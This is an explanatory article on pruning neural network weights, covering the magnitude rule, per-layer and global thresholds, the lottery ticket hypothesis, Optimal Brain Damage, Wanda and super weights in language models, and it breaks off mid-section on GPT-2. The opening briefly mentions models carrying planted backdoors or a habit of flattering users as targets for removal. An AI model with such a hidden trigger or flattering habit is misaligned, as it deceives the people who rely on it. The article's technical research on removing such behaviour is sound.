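# Pruning neural network weights to remove learned behaviour

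## What pruning is and how the magnitude rule works

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network, usually by setting some of its adjustable numbers to zero. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. The most common method, which is also the simplest, removes the numbers closest to zero. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) traces pruning to 1988. More recently, researchers have used pruning for a different purpose, to remove one behaviour from a model, such as a planted backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger) or a habit of flattery, and leave everything else unchanged.

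### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into a probability for each possible label. The steps in between are carried out by *neurons*, small units that each compute a sum. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a *weight*, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. With incoming signals of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.9 and −0.05, the sum of the products is 0.9 × 1 + (−0.05) × 2 = 0.8. A weight's sign determines whether a positive signal raises or lowers the total, and its *magnitude*, or absolute value, determines how strongly.

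Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer receives signals from the one before. The weights between two layers form a matrix, with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. (Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called *perplexity*; lower is better.) The *gradient* holds, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. In its plainest form, each training step moves each weight *w* a little way in the direction that lowers the loss *L*, with η as the step size:

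w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network, usually on fewer examples and often with smaller steps.

Most current language models are *transformers*. Ilin and Richtarik (2025), in *Thanos*, describe large language models as a series of blocks, each with several linear layers, and note that the matrices in those layers contain most of the model's trainable numbers. Each transformer block has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part carries information between positions in the text and typically uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions to draw on, the value matrix determines what to carry over, and the output matrix writes the result back into the model's running state. The MLP works on each position separately. Its up-projection matrix spreads the signal over a wide layer of neurons, and its down-projection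 matrix narrows it again. Many recent models add a gate matrix that scales each of those neurons up or down. Experiments on language models often prune only some of these matrices.

### Masks, single weights and whole neurons

Pruning amounts to multiplication by a *mask*. The mask M has the same shape as the weight matrix W and contains only zeros and ones, and the pruned matrix is the entry-by-entry product:

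Ŵ = M ⊙ W

Applying the mask 1, 0, 1, 0 to a row of weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.1 gives 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0. *Sparsity* is the fraction of weights that are zero, here 50%. In the sum above, masking the weight of −0.05 would change the neuron's total from 0.8 to 0.9.

For small networks, programmers usually keep the mask as a separate object. For large language models, a mask entry for every weight takes too much memory, and Cheng and colleagues note that people commonly write the zeros straight into the matrices. If training continues, the next gradient step can change these zeros, because they are ordinary values. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by applying the mask in every training step to the weights before the network computes its output, to the gradient, and to the weights again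 after the update. The weights need masking again because many training algorithms carry momentum over from earlier steps, which can push a weight off zero even when its current gradient is zero.

A mask can remove individual weights anywhere in the network (unstructured pruning) or whole structures such as neurons (structured pruning). Removing a neuron means zeroing its incoming weights (a row of one matrix), its bias, and its outgoing weights (a column of the next matrix). Engineers can then delete the row and column, leaving smaller ordinary matrices that run faster on any hardware. The scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning save little time without special software or chips.

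Removing single weights is more selective, though. A neuron usually has some useful weights among its useless ones, and removing the neuron removes both. Cheng and colleagues compile figures for OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, pruned by half with a method called LLM Surgeon. Perplexity rose from 10.86 in the unpruned model to 10.97 when the method removed single weights and to 14.90 when it removed whole structures.

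The two kinds of pruning can overlap. Alvarez (2024), in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, points out that once pruning has removed all of a neuron's outgoing connections, its incoming weights have no effect on the output, however large they are, so they can be removed too.

### The magnitude rule

Masks say nothing about which weights to remove. That takes an *importance score*, a number for each weight that estimates how much its removal would change the network's output or loss. *Magnitude pruning* uses the absolute value of the weight itself as the score. The procedure is short:

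1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Take the absolute value of every weight and rank the results.
3. Choose a sparsity *s*, and find the threshold τ below which a fraction *s* of the magnitudes lie.
4. Set every weight below the threshold to zero.
5. If there is time and data for it, fine-tune the surviving weights while holding the zeros in place, then return to step 2 with a higher sparsity.

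Magnitude pruning needs no examples or gradients except during retraining. It also takes little computation. Qureshi and colleagues explain that a selection algorithm can find the threshold without fully sorting the weights, in average time proportional to the number of weights.

The magnitude rule assumes that a small weight has little effect on the network's output. This assumption holds well enough to compress image networks heavily. On language models, according to Ilin and Richtarik, methods that also measure the network's activations on sample text consistently do better.

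### One threshold, or one for each layer

In step 3, the programmer can rank all the network's weights together and apply a single *global* threshold, or rank each layer separately and remove the same fraction from each. If Q_s(·) is the value below which a fraction *s* of a list lies, the global threshold is τ = Q_s(|W|) over all weights, and the per-layer threshold for layer *l* is τ_l = Q_s(|W_l|).

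Take two layers with four weights each and a target of 50% sparsity. Four of the eight weights have to go.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.03, −0.02, 0.06, 0.2 |
| Global rule | 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Per-layer rule | 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0.06, 0.2 |

The four smallest magnitudes overall are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, so the global rule removes three weights from layer 2 and one from layer 1. The per-layer rule removes two from each, so it removes the 0.1 in layer 1 but keeps the 0.06 in layer 2, because layer 2 has two smaller weights.

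Both rules can fail badly, in opposite ways. At 75% sparsity in the same example, the global rule keeps only 0.9 and 0.4, which leaves layer 2 entirely zero, so no signal gets through the network. The per-layer rule would keep 0.9 and 0.2, one weight in each layer. Global magnitude pruning has removed whole layers from real networks at very high sparsity. One published remedy is to set a minimum number of surviving weights per layer.

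The per-layer rule fails when one layer is tiny. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. Its first layer had only 192 weights, spread over 64 filters (a filter is roughly a neuron that slides along its input). Removing 80% of the weights from every layer left the first layer with 38, and 46% of its filters lost all their inputs. After fine-tuning, the macro-F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and counts every traffic type equally, fell from 0.542 to 0.271 across five independently trained networks. It fell by only 0.013 with a global threshold at the same overall sparsity. Leaving the first layer unpruned also prevented the large drop.

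However, Biswas could repair most of the damage in this case without restoring any weight, by recomputing the running averages that the network uses to rescale its signals, so the missing weights did their harm largely through those averages. The practical lesson about tiny layers still holds, and other researchers had built it into their methods. The baselines in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) include an amended per-layer rule that spares the first convolutional layer and keeps at least 20% of the connections in the last fully connected layer. The paper's own method, a magnitude score adapted to each layer, beat both the global and the per-layer rule on several image networks.

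The most common methods for pruning language models treat each layer separately and remove the same share of weights from each. At a 50% target, each of the 32 layers in Meta's LLaMA-2 loses exactly half its weights (*PALS*, 2026). One reason for this approach is that layers differ greatly in scale. Cheng and colleagues mention outlier features up to twenty times larger than others, which makes a single ranking across layers hard to interpret. Another reason, given in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), is that the popular scores estimate damage to a layer's own output, and the same amount of damage may affect the model differently in layer 3 than in layer 30. The method proposed in that paper avoids this problem by estimating the change in the model's overall loss, so it uses one global threshold.

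Uneven pruning does not automatically improve results either. In the *PALS* experiments on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, dividing the sparsity among layers according to their gradients gave a perplexity of 47, compared with 24 when it was divided at random and 11 when it was divided by the size of the signals in each layer.

### Pruning once or in rounds

*One-shot* pruning removes all the weights to be pruned at once. *Iterative* pruning removes some of them, retrains the network, ranks the remaining weights again and removes more. The ranking can change between rounds because retraining adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the removed ones, so a weight that looked dispensable in the full network may matter in the smaller one.

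A typical schedule removes 20% of the surviving weights each round, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights remain after *n* rounds. About half remain after three rounds, and sparsity passes 90% after eleven. The method takes a lot of compute because every round includes retraining.

Whether iterative pruning is worth the extra computation depends partly on how many weights are removed. Cheng and colleagues found that it generally outperformed one-shot pruning on two image networks and a language model. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) suspected that fixed retraining periods had distorted earlier comparisons, so they retrained each network until its performance stopped improving. One-shot pruning then did better on image networks when it removed less than about 80% of the weights, while iterative pruning did better beyond that point and on transformers.

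The one language model Janusz and colleagues tested, a 33-million-weight network that writes children's stories, got worse after one-shot pruning of only 10 to 20% of its weights. Its perplexity fell under iterative pruning, however. They take this as a sign that the model had many redundant weights, but each round also trained it further on the same kind of stories, which could account for some of the gain.

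Pruning can also happen during training. Qureshi and colleagues raise the sparsity a little in every pass through the data and never restore a removed weight. On ResNet-18, an image network, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the unpruned version at sparsities between 70% and 85%. Even one round of retraining takes a lot of compute for models with billions of weights, so the popular methods for language models prune a finished model without retraining it.

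### What Han and colleagues achieved in 2015

Magnitude pruning was in use by the 1990s, but *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Pool and colleagues, 2015) made it standard for modern networks. Han and colleagues trained image classifiers, removed the weights whose magnitudes were below a threshold set for each layer, and retrained what was left. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, a cut of 89%, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, a cut of about 93%. Neither network lost accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

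A single round of pruning could shrink AlexNet about fivefold before accuracy suffered, and repeated rounds raised that to ninefold. These results show that a network can do the same job without nine tenths of its weights once the remaining weights have been retrained. They do not show that the removed weights were idle in the finished network, because retraining accounts for part of the result.

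Han and colleagues also found that the weights left after pruning should keep their learned values. When they gave pruned layers new random weights and retrained them, the results were worse. Other researchers had similar results, and it became accepted that a sparse network could be cut out of a large trained one but was hard to train from scratch.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, challenged that view with a small change to the procedure. They trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, and reset each remaining weight to its initial random value. When they then trained the sparse network alone, it often learned as well as the full network had.

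Frankle and Carbin generalise from this to the hypothesis that a large network with random starting weights θ₀ contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained by itself from those same starting values, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Formally, if the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) at step *j* with test accuracy *a*, then there is a mask *m* with far fewer ones than there are weights, such that the subnetwork trained from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches its own lowest validation loss at some step j′ ≤ j with test accuracy a′ ≥ a. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, by analogy with a lottery, because a large network contains many subnetworks and a few happen to start with a combination of connections and values that trains well.

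The clearest evidence comes from a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. With 21.1% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy was over 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it didn't fall back to the full network's level until 3.6% were left.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same masks but drew new random starting values. The more weights they pruned, the more slowly these networks learned. Accuracy dropped below the original network's with 21.1% of the weights left, whereas the tickets' accuracy did not do so until 2.9% were left. So the pattern of connections could not explain the tickets' results without the starting values.

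The procedure was harder to apply to deeper networks. On VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, it found winning tickets at the usual learning rate (the step size η) only when the experimenters raised the rate gradually from zero at the start of training. They also switched from per-layer to global pruning, for much the same reason seen in the traffic detector. An early layer of VGG-19 has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. They conjectured that pruning all layers at the same rate turns the small ones into bottlenecks, and the later starvation experiments make this more plausible.

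All of these experiments used small images, and finding a ticket required training the network at least fifteen times. Later work narrowed the claim. Frankle's thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, finds trainable subnetworks "from an early point in training" and rewinds the surviving weights to their values at that point instead of their initial values. Cheng and colleagues review studies that found tickets mainly when the learning rate was small or training was too short. Another group found that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, and in their runs the original values made a difference only at higher sparsity.

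The hypothesis gave another reason to trust the magnitude ranking. Besides storing what the network learned, the weights that are large after training show which connections can learn the whole task without the others, given the right starting values.

### Removing what matters least, and removing one thing

Pruning for compression is meant to preserve everything the network does, whereas pruning for behaviour removal is meant to eliminate part of it. Compression removes the weights that matter least to the whole task, and it succeeds when nobody can tell the difference afterwards. Success includes preserving unwanted behaviours, so a perfectly compressed model with a backdoor would still have the backdoor.

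*Targeted pruning* removes the weights that matter most to one behaviour, and it succeeds when that behaviour disappears and the others stay. Unlike the magnitude rule, it removes the highest-ranked weights rather than the lowest, and it needs a different ranking. Removing the largest weights would not target one behaviour, because those weights tend to serve many. A weight's magnitude is the same whether the model is translating a sentence or flattering its user, so removing the flattery requires a score that depends on examples of it.

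## Why large weights usually matter, and when they do not

One explanation for the success of magnitude pruning is that removing the smallest weights changes a network's output less than removing the same number of larger ones. This is a precise version of the common explanation that the largest weights carry most of the network's information, which is hard to test because nobody can say how much information a single weight holds. The precise version can be derived in two short ways, each under certain conditions. Language models break these conditions often enough that some of their largest weights are dispensable.

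### The error in one layer

Consider a linear layer in which w_ij is the weight from input *j* to output *i*. Removing a weight removes its product w_ij x_j from the output. If R_i is the set of inputs that pruning disconnects from output *i*, that output changes by

e_i = −Σ_{j∈R_i} w_ij x_j

Squaring this gives one term, w_ij w_ik x_j x_k, for every pair of removed weights. Suppose that the inputs average zero, all have the same variance σ², and are uncorrelated. Over many examples, the terms with two different inputs then average out to zero, and each term with the same input twice averages w_ij² σ². Adding up all the outputs gives:

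average squared error = σ² × (sum of the squares of the removed weights)

Removing the smallest weights gives the lowest sum, so under these conditions ranking weights by magnitude is exactly right. If the inputs do not average to zero, a change to the bias can absorb the constant part of the error.

Squaring also makes the advantage large. In the row 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.1, the squares add up to 0.9825. The two smallest weights contribute 0.0125 of that, so removing them removes 1.3% of the output's variance, while removing the other two would remove 98.7%. In a real layer with millions of weights, if the values follow a normal distribution around zero, the smaller half contributes only about 7% of the sum of squares, compared with 50% on average for a random half.

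However, the derivation covers only the layer's own output. Later layers can amplify or cancel an error, and some outputs matter more than others.

### The error in the loss

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), estimated the damage to the loss itself. The most direct method would be to delete each weight in turn and measure the loss again, but this would have taken far too long. They used a Taylor series instead, which predicts the loss near the trained weights from its derivatives at that point. If each weight w_i changes by δ_i, the loss changes by

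δL = Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δ_i δ_j + smaller terms

Here g_i is the gradient. The *curvature* h_ii is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes, so when it is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the trained value. The h_ij terms describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on another.

Three approximations shorten the formula. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the first sum disappears. They ignored interactions between weights, which removes the third. They also assumed that the loss is close to quadratic near the minimum, so the smaller terms can go too. Deleting a weight means a change of δ_i = −w_i, which leaves

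importance of w_i = ½ h_ii w_i²

Removing a weight raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × weight². If all weights have the same curvature, ranking them by this increase gives the same order as ranking them by magnitude. If their curvatures differ, the order can reverse. For example, removing a weight of 0.5 with curvature 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125, while removing a weight of 0.1 with curvature 10 raises it by ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. The magnitude rule would delete the second weight because it is smaller, even though deleting it raises the loss four times as much.

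The equal-curvature condition is closely related to the equal-variance condition in the first derivation. If the loss is the squared error in a layer's output, the curvature for w_ij is twice the average square of its input, so inputs with the same average square give equal curvature.

Le Cun and colleagues tested their score on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of the score raised the error considerably less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much more than either that its curve would not fit on the same plot. Magnitude was therefore a useful guide in this network, but the new score was better. The predicted rise in error matched the real one for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the interactions between weights, which the score ignores, grew too large,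 and deleting larger weights made the quadratic approximation less accurate. With retraining, they could delete 60% of the weights with almost no change in performance.

### Weights that depend on one another

Interactions between weights matter because changing one weight can often compensate for deleting another. Suppose two inputs to a neuron nearly always have the same value, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3. Together they contribute about 0.8 times that value to the neuron. Deleting the second weight cuts this contribution by three eighths, but raising the first to 0.8 restores it almost completely.

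Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), proposed, makes this kind of adjustment for every remaining weight. It uses the full matrix H of second derivatives (the *Hessian*), including the interactions. The cost of removing weight *q* and the best change to all the weights, δw, are

cost = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹ e_q

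where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and e_q is a list of zeros with a one in position *q*. The cost already takes the adjustment into account, so a weight that others can replace gets a low score even if it is large. If H has equal values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the ranking reduces to magnitude. If the diagonal values differ, it reduces to Optimal Brain Damage. Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal values in every problem they examined.

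The Optimal Brain Surgeon paper compared three pruning methods on a network of nine weights that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each method chose a different weight to delete. The network still computed XOR perfectly, without retraining, after losing the weight chosen by Optimal Brain Surgeon. When the weight was chosen by magnitude or by Optimal Brain Damage, the network could no longer learn XOR, even with retraining. From other random starting values, these simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. The example shows that retraining cannot repair every wrong deletion, but a network this small has little redundancy, so it does not show that retraining fails in large networks.

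The full method is impractical for modern models because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, therefore applies the same idea to one layer at a time, using the error in that layer's output instead of the loss.

### How training can leave unused weights small

Neither derivation explains why curvature should be anywhere near equal in a real network. Part of the reason that magnitude works may be that training itself makes unimportant weights small. Many training procedures include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

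w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. If the loss does not depend on a weight, the gradient for that weight is zero and only the decay changes it. With ηλ = 0.0001, such a weight loses 63% of its size in 10,000 steps and more than 99% in 50,000.

A weight that helps to reduce the loss resists, because its gradient pushes it back. Suppose that the loss alone would settle the weight at a value w* with curvature *h*. Weight decay moves the balance to

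w = w* × h / (h + λ)

If the curvature *h* is much larger than λ, the weight stays close to w*, and if *h* is much smaller, the weight ends up near zero. With λ = 0.1 and w* = 0.5, a curvature of 10 leaves the weight at 0.495, while a curvature of 0.1 leaves it at 0.25. Small weights therefore tend to have low curvature, which brings the magnitude ranking closer to that of Optimal Brain Damage. Conversely, Le Cun and colleagues noted that repeatedly deleting small weights and retraining approaches a form of weight decay that acts fastest on the smallest weights.

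Weight decay leaves many unnecessary weights behind, though. On three small logic problems, Hassibi and Stork's pruned networks matched the accuracy of networks that other researchers had trained with weight decay. The pruned networks had 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39.

### The same function with different magnitudes

Magnitudes can change without any change in what a network computes. Many neurons use *ReLU*, the function that replaces negative totals with zero. If the total going into a ReLU doubles, so does the output, and the same holds for any positive factor *c*:

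ReLU(c·z) = c · ReLU(z)

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* doesn't change the network's output. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.9 and 0.4 and one outgoing weight of 0.3. Pruning every weight below 0.2 removes none of them. After rescaling with *c* = 10, the weights are 9, 4 and 0.03, and the same threshold removes the outgoing weight, so the neuron no longer affects the output.

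The weights of gated language models can also be rescaled without changing the output. In the MLP of a model such as LLaMA, the gate multiplies the signal from the up-projection matrix, so scaling a neuron's up-projection weights by *c* and its down-projection weights by 1/*c* cancels out.

The Optimal Brain Damage score, ½hw², stays the same when a network is rescaled without changing its output, because a weight *w* that grows by a factor of *c* has its curvature *h* divided by c². Magnitude alone cannot determine a weight's importance, since rescaling could make the magnitude rule remove the network's most useful neurons first.

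Ordinary training seldom produces such lopsided weights, and weight decay discourages them. For a given function, the decay penalty is lowest when the squares of each neuron's incoming weights add up to the same total as the squares of its outgoing weights.

### Inputs of very different sizes

In language models, a more common problem is that some inputs are far larger than others. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on the earlier discovery of *outlier features*. Once a model has around 6 billion weights, a few of the signals passing between its layers become about 100 times larger than typical ones, though the survey by Cheng and colleagues gives a smaller ratio of up to 20. Setting these signals to zero badly damages the model's predictions.

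A small weight on a very large input can contribute more than a large weight on an ordinary one. With a weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 and a weight of 0.5 on an input of 1, the contributions are 10 and 0.5, and the magnitude rule removes the wrong weight. Sun and colleagues therefore multiply each weight's magnitude by the size of its input:

S_ij = |w_ij| · ‖x_j‖₂

Wanda, named after "weights and activations", scores each weight w_ij by multiplying its absolute value by the square root of the sum of the squared values of input *j* over some sample text. It needs only 128 passages of ordinary text and no gradients. In the first derivation, if inputs are uncorrelated, removing w_ij adds w_ij² times the average square of input *j* to the error. This increase is the square of Wanda's score, apart from a constant factor, so Wanda does not need the condition of equal variance.

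Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in the linear layers of seven models, without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA 30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.56 |
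| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 |

Wanda did better than magnitude pruning on every model, by a wide margin on most of the smaller ones. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023) found similar results in *Beyond Size*, where perplexity on LLaMA-2 7B was 16.03 with magnitude pruning and 6.92 with Wanda. Their team includes Wanda's first author, so this is not a fully independent check.

The methods in the two columns differ in both how they score weights and which weights they compare. The magnitude method compared all the weights in a layer, whereas Wanda compared only the weights leading to the same output. When Sun and colleagues compared weights across the whole layer for both methods on LLaMA 7B, perplexity was 17.29 with the magnitude score and 7.95 with Wanda's, so the score accounts for most of the gain.

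Another test shows more directly that input size is the problem. It used the plain magnitude score but compared each weight only with others that receive the same input, and perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86. Input size cannot affect the ranking within such a group, so magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT's score all pick the same weights. Much of magnitude pruning's failure on LLaMA 7B therefore came from comparing weights on ordinary inputs with weights on very large ones.

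At this sparsity, adjusting the surviving weights, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does, helped less than ranking the weights better. It lowered the perplexity of magnitude pruning to 12.56 but did not improve Wanda's. At 70% sparsity, it lowered Wanda's perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, which is still far worse than the unpruned model's.

None of this fully removes the assumption of equal curvature. Das and colleagues say that they treat the loss as equally sensitive to every output in a layer, and that Wanda implicitly does the same. They also dropped the assumption that the gradient is zero by adding a gradient term to the score, but this lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B only from 6.92 to 6.86. Gradients matter more when the aim is to single out one behaviour.

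### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of a weight whose importance depends on its input. Setting a single weight of LLaMA 7B to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211, cut its average accuracy on seven question sets from 70.1% to 35.1%, and made it write gibberish. When they instead kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, some of them larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

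Yu and colleagues call such a weight a *super weight*. In every model they examined, it was in the down-projection matrix of an MLP, usually in an early layer. Just before that matrix, the gate and up-projection together produce an unusually large signal in one neuron. The super weight multiplies that signal and adds an enormous value to the model's running state. This value stays at the same position and almost the same size through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight in LLaMA 7B shrank the value by 75%.

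A later paper, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), traces the enormous signal back to neuron 7890, which has exceptionally large weights in the gate and up-projection matrices. The first token of the text (a token is a word or part of one) activates this neuron strongly, while later tokens barely activate it. Most of the neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few large ones carry the signal into particular dimensions of the running state, such as dimension 2533. Yu and colleagues list the same two numbers as the coordinates of the super weight in LLaMA-2 7B.

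Losing the enormous signal explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the signal, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy. Deleting the weight also made the model far more likely to predict common function words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

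Finding a super weight takes one run of the model on one prompt. Yu and colleagues looked for the layer where the input and output of the down-projection matrix both spike. The input spike's position gives the weight's column, and the output spike's position gives its row. Most models had no more than three super weights, and the highest count was six.

Other models have larger parts with a similar role. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that divide each MLP into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, removing three chosen for their extreme outputs raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing experts at random left it at 8.71.

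An unusually large signal is not always essential. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing the largest signal channel from LLaDA-8B, a model that does not generate text strictly from left to right, made it repeat itself. Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy only slightly. LLaDA's largest channel was up to five times as large as the next, while no single channel dominated in Llama.

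### Zeroing the largest weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the deletion experiment on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). In five models they zeroed super weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had found through activations, and in the other five they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projection matrices. ARC-Easy, in the last column, is a set of school science questions, mostly with four choices, so guessing scores about 25%.

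| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Positions found through activations* | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| *Largest weights* | | | |
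| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

All five models in the first group collapsed, although OLMo-7B kept much of its multiple-choice accuracy. Choosing among four fixed answers is easier than writing text, so a model can still do it fairly well after losing the ability to write. The second group showed no measurable change. Weight size alone does not explain the difference, because the largest weights in Qwen2.5 (1.20) are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (0.83).

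One weakness of the experiment is that its two groups contain different models. It does show that a model's largest weights can be dispensable. Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models, but the five models in the second group may still have super weights, because the researchers never used activations to search for them.

The paper also gives inconsistent accounts of how the researchers chose the OLMo weights. According to one passage in the methods section, they chose them by magnitude. But the results table and main text give the positions from Yu and colleagues, and the discussion of limitations is consistent with this, so the methods passage is probably a mistake.

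Super weights do not seem to depend on the input. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine positions produced the largest spikes every time. This makes super weights poor targets for removing one behaviour, because deleting them damages everything the model writes. That damage includes the chosen behaviour, so any method that ranks weights by their effect on it risks selecting super weights.

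A model that has lost its super weight can be largely repaired without restoring that weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting the super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small correction to one row of the matrix. This recovered about 93% of the lost performance without recreating the missing weight. Restoring the super weight may also not be enough to repair a damaged model. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a compressed LLaMA-2 7B brought its super weight back to within 0.0001 of the original value. The same procedure restored a layer with no super weight about equally well, which suggests that the compression damage was not confined to that weight.

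### The largest changes in fine-tuning

If one looks for a behaviour that fine-tuning added, an obvious guess is that it sits in the weights that changed most. Subramanian and colleagues tested a version of this with *LoRA*, a common way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a change ΔW as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here *r* is the small dimension that B and A share, and α is a scaling constant. Every entry of W can change, but not independently of the others.

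The two OLMo models were fine-tuned on ARC-Easy questions with LoRA to find the 1,000 positions where ΔW was largest, then trained again with the parts of B and A that determine ΔW at those positions frozen. Over three runs, OLMo-1B scored 62.77% with the positions frozen and 62.72% without. OLMo-7B scored 64.09% with them frozen and 65.07% without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

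The model could learn the task without using the positions where the first training run had made its largest changes. This does not show that those changes were unimportant after the first run, because a new run can put the same skill elsewhere. A pruning experiment would have to set the changes to zero in the finished model and measure what it lost, which nobody did.

Important weights are also not necessarily easy to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 weights they had ranked as OLMo-1B's top super weights and froze the rest, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to 25.30%, about the level of guessing. Training the top 4,096 gave 26.30%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.18%, although they ran that comparison only once.

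### An ambiguous result in GPT-2

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, October 2026) seems at first to show that magnitude pruning does worse than random pruning. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed whole neurons and attention heads (parallel units in the attention part of a layer) from GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights, choosing them either by magnitude or at random. They then tested whether the model could complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann" rather than "Tom".

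The intact model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. Removing 30% of the neurons at random reduced this to 35.6%, and removing them by magnitude reduced it to 17.7%. In a second test, the model had to give an end year later than a given start year. The intact model scored 94.0%, compared with 33.8% after random neuron removal and 0.2% after removal by magnitude.

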